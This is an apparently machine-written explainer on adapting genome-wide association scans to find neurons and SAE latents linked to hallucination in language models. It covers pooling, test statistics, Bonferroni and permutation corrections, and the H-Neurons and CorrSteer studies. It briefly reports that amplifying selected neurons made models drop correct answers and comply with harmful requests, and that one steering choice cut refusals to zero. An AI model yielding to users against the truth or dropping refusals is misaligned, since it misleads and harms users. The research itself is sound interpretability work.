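# Association scans for finding the parts of a neural network linked to a behaviour

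## What an association scan is and how it carries over to a neural network

An association scan searches a trained neural network for the parts linked to a chosen behaviour, such as hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. The researcher measures how active each component is on many inputs and tests whether that activity is associated with the behaviour. Components that pass a strict statistical threshold are called hits. The procedure comes from human genetics, where a genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests very many DNA variants, one at a time, for a link with a disease or other trait. Geneticists have spent about twenty years learning how such tests go wrong.

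### The genetic original

The DNA of any two people is almost identical, and most of the common differences are changes of a single chemical letter. A position where such a difference occurs is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, and usually has two versions in the population. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so a person has zero, one or two copies of the rarer version. This count is the person's genotype at that position. A typical study uses a chip to read 500,000 to a million positions, according to Bush and Moore's (2012) tutorial, *Chapter 11: Genome-Wide Association Studies*. The study also records a trait for each person, which may be a quantity, such as blood cholesterol, or a yes-or-no fact, with patients as cases and other people as controls. Bush and Moore prefer quantities where they exist, because sorting people into cases and controls is a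 cruder measurement and reduces statistical power.

The test itself is an ordinary regression. In the notation of Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, the model for variant *j* is

Y = Xᵀβ + Gⱼθⱼ + εⱼ

Here Y is a person's trait, Gⱼ the genotype at variant *j*, X a list of other known influences such as age and sex, β their effects, and εⱼ whatever remains unexplained. The scan estimates θⱼ, the change in the trait for each extra copy of the rarer version. It fits this regression once per variant, leaving out all the other variants. Each fit gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if θⱼ were zero. For yes-or-no traits, scans use logistic regression instead.

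A million such tests at the usual cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 hits from variants with no effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which for a million tests gives the field's standard threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Risch and Merikangas (1996) arrived at this figure in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, years before anyone could run such a study. They assumed 100,000 human genes with five variants in each and two versions of every variant, which makes a million tests. Humans have far fewer genes than that, but the threshold remained in use because later estimates, made a different way, came close to it. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so their tests partly repeat one another, and the correction needs to count only independent tests. The HapMap project, which charted these correlations, estimated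 150 independent tests for every 500,000 letters of DNA in people of European descent. That comes to 900,000 to a million over a genome of about three billion letters, according to *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource*. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) applied permutation, which breaks any true link between genotype and trait, to real British genotypes and got a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

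Geneticists display the result as a Manhattan plot, in which each variant is a dot. The horizontal axis shows the variant's position along the chromosomes, and the vertical axis shows the negative base-10 logarithm of its p-value, so the threshold is a line at about 7.3. Hits form narrow towers above the line, like a skyline, because variants near one that affects the trait are often correlated with it and so have low p-values too. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. Because of it, a tower marks a stretch of DNA, and the highest dot in it may be a variant that doesn't affect the trait.

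The next step is to replicate the result in people who were not in the first study. Bush and Moore ask for the same definition of the trait, the same population, an effect of similar size in the same direction, and preferably a larger sample. The larger sample is a precaution against the winner's curse, the tendency for the first reported effect to be larger than the true one. This happens because, among many noisy estimates, those that pass a strict threshold tend to be the ones that noise has inflated.

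The first GWAS appeared in 2005, and a 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium led to a surge in such studies, according to *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies*. A public database, *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*, now holds more than 625,000 lead associations for over 15,000 traits. The largest study described in *15 years of GWAS discovery* (Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues, 2023) examined height in more than five million people. It found about 12,000 variants that together account for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, so any one variant accounts for very little.

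### Why geneticists stopped picking candidates

Before association scans, geneticists studying common diseases mostly worked with candidate genes. They chose a gene whose known biology suggested it might play a role in the disease, read a few variants in it, and compared patients with controls. *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* describes these studies as having small samples and no shared standards for analysis.

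Its record was poor. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) counted 166 reported associations that had each been studied three or more times. Six of them replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 were found again at least once. Some of these were probably real effects too weak for small studies to detect reliably, and some may have been reported again because journals preferred positive results. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001), a meta-analysis of 370 studies on 36 associations, found that first results correlated only modestly with later ones and often overstated the effect.

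A much harder test came later, for depression. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) examined the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each for a link with the illness. It used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and analyses registered in advance. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes nobody had suspected. So, at least for depression, the older findings can't be explained as weak but real effects.

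Most of a field's findings can be false if few of the variants it tests have real effects. If one in a thousand has a real effect, and studies detect real effects 80% of the time (a generous assumption), then testing 1,000 variants at a threshold of 0.05 will produce an average of 0.8 true findings and about 50 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the findings would be true. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, there would be almost no false findings, but studies would need larger samples to keep the same 80% detection rate. Risch and Merikangas argued in 1996 that geneticists could collect samples that large. They calculated that 949 families would be enough, even at the strict threshold, to detect a variant with a frequency of 50% that multiplies the risk of disease by 1.5 per copy. Linkage analysis, the older method of looking for DNA that affected siblings share more often than chance allows, would have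 needed 17,997 families.

In a scan, the number of tests is also known, so readers can correct for it. If someone tries ten candidate genes and publishes only the one that worked, readers see one test and cannot correct for the other nine. The same thing can easily happen with networks when a researcher looks at the texts that most strongly activate a few dozen neurons, finds one neuron with a suggestive pattern, and reports it as a neuron for hallucination. Such findings may not fail as often as candidate genes did, but they also leave tests unreported and appeal to plausibility.

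### The parts of a network that a scan can test

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers, called the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. The network computes the probabilities of the next token from the stream's final state.

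Attention heads and neurons both add to the residual stream. An attention head gathers information from earlier positions in the text and writes it into the current one. A neuron works within a single position. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, to the stream. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. That makes 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in total, far fewer than in current models.

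A component's activation is the number it produces on a given input. A neuron produces one number at every token. An attention head produces a list of numbers, so a researcher has to reduce the list to a single number, for instance by taking its overall size or the part that lies along a chosen direction.

Neurons have the drawback that many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, report the same of attention heads and argue that networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture. One alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and simpler network that researchers train to rewrite a set of activations **x**, often the residual stream, as a sum:

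**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

Training sets the constant **b** and the directions **d**, which then stay fixed. The SAE computes the strengths f, which are zero or positive, separately for each token. There are usually many more directions than numbers in **x**, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few directions are in use at any one token. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent, and its strength f is called its activation. A feature is a single property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, but only some do.

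A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations, such as whether the coming answer will be false, given the residual stream. It usually uses many activations together, whereas the basic scan tests one component at a time. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, and the same is true of scans. Finding causes requires changing something inside the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average, and the researcher observes how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as the direction **d** of one latent, to push the output a certain way.

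### Prompts as individuals, components as variants

The method carries over to a neural network almost directly. The data in a genetic study form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each variant. In a scan of a network, each row is a prompt, each column is a component, and each cell holds an activation. Another column records the behaviour, and the scan runs the same regression once for each component.

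| In a GWAS | In a scan of one network |
|---|---|
| A person | A prompt, with the network's response to it |
| A variant | A component: a neuron, an attention head or an SAE latent |
| The genotype: 0, 1 or 2 copies | The activation: a number on a continuous scale, at every token |
| The trait, such as height or a diagnosis | The behaviour, such as whether the answer is false |
| Age, sex and ancestry | Topic, length and wording of the prompt |
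| Correlation between neighbouring variants | Correlation between components anywhere in the network |
| A second group of people | New prompts |
| Laboratory experiments on a gene | Ablation and steering |

Some rows involve decisions that a geneticist never faces. A person has one genotype at each position, but a component has as many activations as the prompt has tokens, so the researcher must choose between the last token, the maximum, the average or something else. The behaviour must be defined as carefully as a diagnosis. Bush and Moore credit part of the success of genetic studies of multiple sclerosis to written criteria that different doctors could apply consistently. A scan for hallucination needs equally firm rules on what makes an answer false, whether a person or another model grades it. The threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ does not apply to a neural network, because it is based on the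 human genome. For the 36,864 neurons of the small GPT-2, the Bonferroni correction would give a threshold of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Where the correspondence breaks

The most serious difference is the source of the explanatory variable. A person's inherited genotype is fixed at conception, before the trait appears, so a disease cannot alter it. It is also determined by chance, because a parent who carries both versions of a variant passes on each with a probability of 50%. Risch and Merikangas base their calculations on a test that uses this fact. If such parents have passed one version to their affected children clearly more than half the time, that version is associated with the disease. Inheritance is therefore somewhat like random assignment in an experiment. The assignment is random only within families, so geneticists have to correct for differences in ancestry across a population.

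Activations are not shuffled at random the way genes are in inheritance. The network computes both its activations and its answer from the same prompt. Language models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, so the activation of a neuron that responds to rare surnames will be associated with false answers even if no later part of the network uses it. Order in time also helps less than it does in genetics. A language model reads its own output back as it writes, so an activation in the middle of an answer can be a consequence of the false statement. Taking the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, removes that problem, but the surname neuron will still be associated with false answers.

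Networks also differ from genomes in layout. Correlation between variants mostly fades with distance along the chromosome, so hits form narrow towers on a Manhattan plot. The neurons in a layer have no such order, so renumbering them and moving their weights along with them doesn't change what the network computes. A Manhattan plot of a network can run from the first layer to the last, but correlated hits may be anywhere in it. Scans that treat whole models as individuals have a further complication, because a neuron in one network has no obvious counterpart in another trained separately, whereas a position in the genome is the same in everyone.

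In other ways a network is easier to study. Sharkey and colleagues stress that researchers have a degree of access to and control over artificial networks that biology does not permit. They can read all the activations, without the gaps and reading errors of a DNA chip. To test whether the surnames are responsible, a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ only in how rare the name is, or that keep the name and vary the question. New prompts take computing time instead of years of recruitment, although a million variations on one template carry much less information than a million prompts that people wrote independently. Most importantly, the researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a component intact and once with it ablated, which in genetics would require the same person to live the same life again with one letter of DNA changed.

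Although every component of a network is open to experiment, the main reason to scan for associations first is that a scan takes far less computation. One pass of the network over a prompt yields the activations of all its components, so a scan over 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 passes. Ablating each neuron of the small GPT-2 separately on the same prompts would take almost 37 million passes. A scan can shorten the list of components enough to make experiments practical, though it may drop a component that matters to the behaviour but shows no association by itself.

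### A method without a founding paper

Published work that combines neural networks and GWAS often uses the network to study human DNA, rather than studying the network itself. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease* (2014), an early example, proposes a neural network as a more powerful replacement for the standard test of each variant. In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish 1,814 patients in an Estonian schizophrenia cohort from 7,325 controls using 290,522 variants. They then measured how strongly each prediction depended on each variant, and favoured variants that scored highly across ten networks with different random starting points. Such studies look for hits among the network's inputs, which are places in the genome,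 and do not test its neurons.

Scans of the components themselves have no founding paper, and no published study appears to apply the whole genetic procedure to them, from testing each component through to replication. The practice has to be put together from separate lines of research. One is what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, which includes probes and looks for the components that correspond to a given concept. Ablation and steering come from experimental work on networks. Methods for handling thousands of variables at once come from statistics. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) include explainable AI among the areas to which their field could contribute.

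## Running a scan over the components of one model

A scan of one model starts with a rule for which answers count as hallucinations. For short factual questions, a simple rule marks an answer false if it contains none of the accepted answers on a list. Under this rule, a refusal such as "I don't know" also counts as false, so some of the hits could be components linked to refusing. Language models also usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they have computed, so they may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both problems by asking each question ten times and keeping only those that the model got right every time, or wrong every time without refusing. This makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out questions that the model answers inconsistently, and the hits may not apply to those.

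The answers without the behaviour need the same care, because a hit only reflects a difference between two sets of texts. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, illustrate this with a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the comparison texts name only other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass the test. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will pass too. One remedy is to use matched pairs. For concepts such as hedging, Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, rewrote each passage without the words that mark the concept and left the rest unchanged. Matched pairs are harder to make for hallucination, because the researcher can't choose which answers the model gets wrong.

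### One score for each component

The researcher runs the model over each prompt and answer, saves the activations, and reduces each component's values a₁, a₂, …, a_T over the T tokens to a single score. Common choices are:

- the last token: a_T
- the mean: (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T
- the maximum: the largest of a₁, a₂, …, a_T
- answer tokens only: the mean over just the tokens that state the answer, such as "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney"

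*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several more, including the highest average over any short run of tokens.

A component's maximum activation over a text preserves brief signals that the mean dilutes. Suppose an SAE latent is zero on 99 tokens and 8 on one other. Its maximum is 8, its mean is 0.08, and its last-token score is almost certainly zero. A neuron that stays at 0.5 throughout scores 0.5 on all three. But the maximum also tends to grow with text length, because a longer text gives a component more chances to reach a high value. If false answers are longer than true ones, components unrelated to falsehood can become hits.

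The rule for pooling a latent's activations across tokens can greatly change the result. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) scanned for SAE latents linked to good answers and then steered the model with them. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the unsteered model refused 44.6% of the time. Steering raised this to 67.5% with max pooling and lowered it to zero with mean pooling. The two rules gave identical results on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single token and there is nothing to pool. The pooling rule also sets the steering strength in this method, so the choice of latents may not explain the whole gap.

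No single pooling rule is best for every concept. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), Agarwal compared 19 rules on 17 concepts in three models. The last token worked best for recognising sentences about environmental matters, and the maximum worked best for social matters and corporate governance. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764, but the gap widened to between 0.04 and 0.11 for concepts of medium difficulty. These probes read the whole residual stream. A scan of single components may be more sensitive to the choice of rule, because other components can't make up for a signal lost in pooling.

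Using the same token positions throughout also matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token but scored each text by its maximum over all tokens, which was worse in every case.

For hallucination, there is a good argument for reading activations at the answer tokens. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found a strong signal of whether an answer would be correct immediately after the prompt. The signal weakened as the text went on and peaked again at the exact answer tokens. But activations at an answer token such as "Sydney" also reflect the word itself. If the model often gives famous cities as wrong answers, a neuron that responds to famous cities may become a hit.

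### The statistic for a single component

With one score per answer, the scan can compare the two groups. For example, a neuron might have a mean activation of 1.2 on 200 hallucinated answers and 1.0 on 200 faithful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The table shows the usual statistics, where m₁ and m₀ are the two means, s is the standard deviation, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of answers. The last two values assume that activations are normally distributed within each group.

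| Statistic | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | m₁ − m₀ | 0.2 |
| Cohen's d | (m₁ − m₀) / s | 0.4 |
| t | d × √(n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)) | 4.0 |
| Correlation r | t / √(t² + n₁ + n₀ − 2) | 0.20 |
| AUC | P(a₁ > a₀) + ½ P(a₁ = a₀) | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression coefficient | b in log(p / (1 − p)) = c + b·a | 0.8 |

In the AUC formula, a₁ and a₀ are the activations on one random answer from each group. In the regression, p is the probability that an answer with activation *a* is a hallucination, and b = 0.8 means that each extra unit of activation multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

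Cohen's d measures how far apart the groups are, and t measures how strong the evidence is that they differ at all. Here the square root in the formula for t is √(200 × 200 / 400) = 10, so t = 0.4 × 10 = 4.0. With only 20 answers in each group, d would still be 0.4, but t would be about 1.3, which is weak evidence of a difference. A t of 4.0 has a p-value of about 0.00008, which would look convincing if only one neuron were tested but would miss the threshold of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for testing all the neurons of the small GPT-2. Even if the association is real, it is weak. Calling every answer with an activation above 1.1 a hallucination would be right about 58% of the time.

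These statistics overlap a great deal. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, for a single component, the correlation determines the mean difference and the linear probe coefficient once the scale is known. When every component has the same number of answers, ranking by the size of d, t or r gives the same order. The raw mean difference gives a different order because it favours neurons whose activations are generally large. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values affect it much less than they affect a mean.

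That can be a disadvantage with SAE latents, which are at zero most of the time. A latent that is active on ten of the 200 hallucinated answers and on none of the faithful ones has an AUC of only 0.525, because almost every comparison is a tie. Gurnee and colleagues report precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it detects. This latent would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall may point to a component for something narrower than the behaviour, such as one kind of false answer. Low precision with high recall may point to a component for something broader, or for several things at once.

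The simple statistics do well in practice. Gurnee and colleagues compared ways of choosing neurons for over 100 features, such as the language of a text, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With only the best neuron, the mean difference scored 0.832 in 0.3 seconds, while the most elaborate method scored 0.831 in 53 seconds. Methods with similar accuracy may still choose different neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) compared the top neurons chosen by several methods, including one based on mean differences, and found only partial overlap.

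### Testing components separately or together

The tests so far are marginal: each considers one component and ignores the others. A joint scan puts all the components into one regression, which gives each a weight. In a large model this requires some restriction, because there are far more components than answers. An ordinary regression with 300,000 columns and 2,000 rows has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. The most common restriction is an L1 penalty. For logistic regression, the scan chooses the weights θ that minimise

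−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where yᵢ is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a faithful one, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of a hallucination. The first sum measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The second charges a price λ for every unit of weight, so a component keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than it costs. Most weights end up at exactly zero, and the rest mark the hits.

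A marginal scan and a joint regression can each select neurons that the other leaves out. Suppose neuron A responds to false answers and also to long questions, while neuron B responds only to long questions, which are no more likely to get false answers than short ones. A marginal scan will find A and reject B. A joint regression may select both, because subtracting B's activation from A's removes the effect of question length. If two neurons carry nearly the same information about false answers, a marginal scan will report both, but a joint regression with an L1 penalty will often keep only one, and small changes in the data can decide which.

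A joint scan of this kind also produces no p-values. The number of hits depends on λ, which the researcher usually sets by testing the regression on held-out answers. Good predictions on those answers do not show that the scan has chosen the best components. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) found that a linear probe using a small set of neurons was more accurate when a different method chose the neurons than when they were the ones ranked highest by the probe's own weights.

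### The H-Neurons study

Researchers had looked for neurons behind particular behaviours well before they looked for hallucination neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) lists several such searches, including searches for knowledge neurons, which are linked to the recall of facts, and skill neurons, whose activations predict the right label in a task. In work on safety neurons, intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons restored 90% of its safe behaviour.

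Falsehood at first seemed a poor candidate for a scan, because Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that separated true from false statements and did not find one. Probes that used few neurons did badly, and accuracy rose with more neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer at about 1,024. They suspected that even this probe was detecting the model's reaction to unexpected words. However, they used ready-made statements, whereas a scan for hallucination studies text the model writes itself.

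Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University published such a scan in December 2025. They took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. After the ten-answer filter, they had 1,000 examples that the model consistently got right and 1,000 that it consistently got wrong. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that stated the answer.

They did not use raw activations, because a large activation can have little effect if the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream is short. Their score, called CETT, measures the neuron's contribution relative to the output of its whole layer:

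CETTⱼ = |zⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here zⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, wⱼ is the direction it adds, and h is the sum of what all the neurons in the layer add at that token. The bars ‖ ‖ denote vector length. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 20, the neuron's score is 0.05. The score does not depend on the sign of the activation. It also falls when the rest of the layer becomes more active, even if the neuron does not change.

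For each response, they averaged every neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens, which gave two rows of data. They labelled a row 1 if it came from the answer tokens of a hallucinated response, and 0 otherwise. They then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to these rows and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Because of the labelling, a neuron gets little weight if it is active throughout hallucinated responses, or whenever the model states an answer, true or false.

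They chose the penalty strength that gave the highest sum of the regression's accuracy on held-out data and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This steers the choice away from sets of neurons that the model needs to answer questions. It also means that the selection depends partly on an intervention, not on association alone.

The selected sets contained from 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons. Cavus and colleagues count 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, so its share of 0.10 per thousand is about 35 neurons. To test the selected neurons, Gao and colleagues sampled one new response per question and compared the regression with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy of both on TriviaQA, on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and on questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with an invented name.

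| Model | Selected per 1,000 neurons | TriviaQA: selected / random (%) | BioASQ: selected / random (%) | Invented things: selected / random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
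| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons beat random ones in every model, by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 8 to 15 points on a fourth collection, NQ-Open. They did worse only in Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they scored 43.1% and random ones 50.6%, although Gao and colleagues describe the advantage as holding across all models and settings.

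In Mistral-7B, random neurons were enough to recognise 80.9% of the cases with invented things, so much of the signal in that model was available almost anywhere. The scan's neurons beat the random ones, which shows that the scan chose better than chance, but other small sets of neurons might have done as well. Cavus and colleagues later re-examined the method on this point because many neurons are strongly correlated with one another.

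Another test suggests that the hits depend on the kind of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the scan on five models and six subjects. The average AUC was 0.783 when they trained and tested on the same subject, and 0.563 when they tested on a different one. The earlier scan had good results on biomedical questions, but the two studies differ in both the behaviour and the score. BioASQ, like TriviaQA, asks for facts, while Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong answer is more an error of judgement than an invented fact. They also computed the contribution as the activation times the length of the neuron's direction, without dividing by the layer's output.

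Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests, although the increase was not steady in some models. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. These four tests do not measure how often the model gives false answers to ordinary questions, the behaviour the scan targeted. Vankadar (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found that medical hallucinations were easy to detect in a model's activations but hard to correct by steering the neurons most associated with them.

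In the last part of the study, Gao and colleagues examined when the neurons acquire their role. Companies train a base model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues took the regressions they had fitted to the tuned models and applied them unchanged to the base models. They measured success by AUC because tuning shifts the general level of activations, which would make a fixed cut-off unreliable. The regressions did better than chance in all six base models. In most of them, tuning had also changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of other neurons. These results are good evidence that the association exists before tuning, but weaker evidence that these neurons are special in the base model, because the regressions were compared with chance, and random neurons had already done better than chance in the tuned models.

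### A correlation scan over SAE latents

CorrSteer, which Cho and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is closer to the marginal scans of genetics. It tests SAE latents, about 16,000 in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B. For each latent *i*, it computes the correlation between the latent's activation zᵢ and a score *y* for how good the answer was:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(y))

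The program can calculate this from running totals and discard the activations after each prompt, so memory use does not grow with the number of prompts. A full run on 4,000 examples, including the evaluation, took about nine minutes on one graphics card. The activations come from the tokens the model generates, not from the question, because the aim is to find latents that can change the output.

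The main version of the method takes the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer and steers with all of them together, each at its average activation on good answers. Because it picks the best latent in each layer without correcting for how many it tried, it depends heavily on having enough data. If 16,000 latents had no link with the score and varied independently, the highest correlation among them would typically be about 0.06 with 4,000 examples, but nearly 0.4 with 108. Cho and colleagues recommend 4,000 examples, but they had only 108 for HarmBench, and the results there varied widely between runs.

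Steering raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 52.2% to 55.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers and so is the closest of the tests to hallucination, accuracy barely changed, going from 3.8% to 3.7%. A control run repeated the procedure with the scores shuffled among the answers, similar to a permutation test in genetics. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.2%, and steering randomly chosen latents gave 6.3%, so the method clearly depends on which latents it selects. But guessing among four options would give 25%, so steering in these controls must have damaged the model's ability to answer at all, and beating them is a weak test. The gain of about three points over the unsteered model is a better measure of what the scan found.

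Some of that gain could have come from latents that only help the model answer in the right format. To check, Cho and colleagues removed the latents for punctuation, code and other formatting, which were the top choice in 11 of 25 layers. The remaining 14 latents, for subjects such as medicine and mathematics, still produced 89% of the improvement.

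## Controlling false hits when thousands of components are tested

A scan of Gemma-3-4B tests 348,160 neurons. If none of them were linked to hallucination, about 17,400 would have a p-value below 0.05. With 200 hallucinated and 200 faithful answers, as in the earlier example, about 26 would reach a t of 4 or more in either direction by chance, so the neuron with t = 4.0 in that example would not stand out. If the neurons also varied independently, the strongest would typically have a t of about 4.8, or a Cohen's d of 0.48.

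Statisticians measure false hits in two ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability that the whole scan produces at least one false hit. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false hits among the hits. A list of 1,000 hits that includes 20 false ones counts as a family-wise error, even though only 2% of the hits are false.

### Bonferroni and Holm

For Gemma-3-4B, the Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of 0.05 / 348,160, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Each neuron with no link to the behaviour has that probability of passing. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false hit among the 348,160 neurons is at most 0.05. This holds even if the neurons aren't independent.

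With 200 answers in each group, a neuron now needs a t of about 5.4 to count as a hit. A neuron with a true d of 0.4 would reach that in only about 9% of scans. Collecting a few hundred more answers per group would solve this. To detect such a neuron 80% of the time, a researcher needs about 470 answers per group when testing all 348,160 neurons, compared with about 100 when testing that neuron alone.

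The Holm correction slightly improves on Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer hits. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used it in a scan of 24,576 SAE latents from one layer of the small GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here Mary. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts, and 146 latents passed the correction. Holm's threshold rose only from 2.03 × 10⁻⁶ for the first latent to 2.05 × 10⁻⁶ for the 146th, so the two corrections are practically the same in a scan of this size.

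Correcting for multiple tests only rules out chance as the explanation for a hit. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scan, the strongest hit was a latent labelled as responding to cryptographic keys. It was active almost exclusively on the 45 prompts in which John gave Mary "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those. When they left these prompts out, five latents passed the correction instead of 146, but only 19 failures remained, so the scan also had much less power.

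### Shuffling the labels

As in genetics, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. Permutation avoids this by measuring the risk of a false hit on the data themselves:

1. Shuffle the labels (hallucinated or faithful) among the answers, and leave each answer's row of activations as it is.
2. Compute t for every neuron and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.
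4. Count a neuron as a hit if its t on the real labels is above that value.

Shuffling keeps each row intact, so the shuffled data contain the same correlations between neurons as the real data. Duplicating every neuron would halve the Bonferroni threshold but leave the maxima unchanged.

The method also gives each neuron a p-value that already accounts for the number of tests. If b of the K recorded maxima are at least as large as the neuron's own t, the p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + K). Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, use the same formula in a related test and note that adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the p-value valid when the number of draws is limited. With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.001. That is low enough for a p-value that is already adjusted, but a researcher who permuted each neuron separately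 and then applied Bonferroni would need about seven million shuffles to reach the threshold of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

Permutation is especially useful for SAE latents, because the usual p-value for t is unreliable when a latent is at zero on almost every answer. The latent from the previous section is active on ten of 200 hallucinated answers and on none of the 200 faithful ones. Shuffled labels would put all ten in the same group about 0.17% of the time, so the latent's permutation p-value can't come close to a threshold of 10⁻⁶, however strongly it activates. In a scan of 24,576 latents over these 400 answers, a latent must be active on at least 20 answers to be able to pass Bonferroni. The researcher can drop rarer latents before the scan to reduce the number of tests, which is legitimate because counting active answers doesn't involve the labels.

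The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. If there are ten answers to each question, the researcher should move each question's ten labels together, since answers to the same question resemble each other. Shuffling breaks every link between labels and text, so it can't show whether the hits come from the topics of the prompts, or whether an untrained network would produce as many.

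### Benjamini–Hochberg

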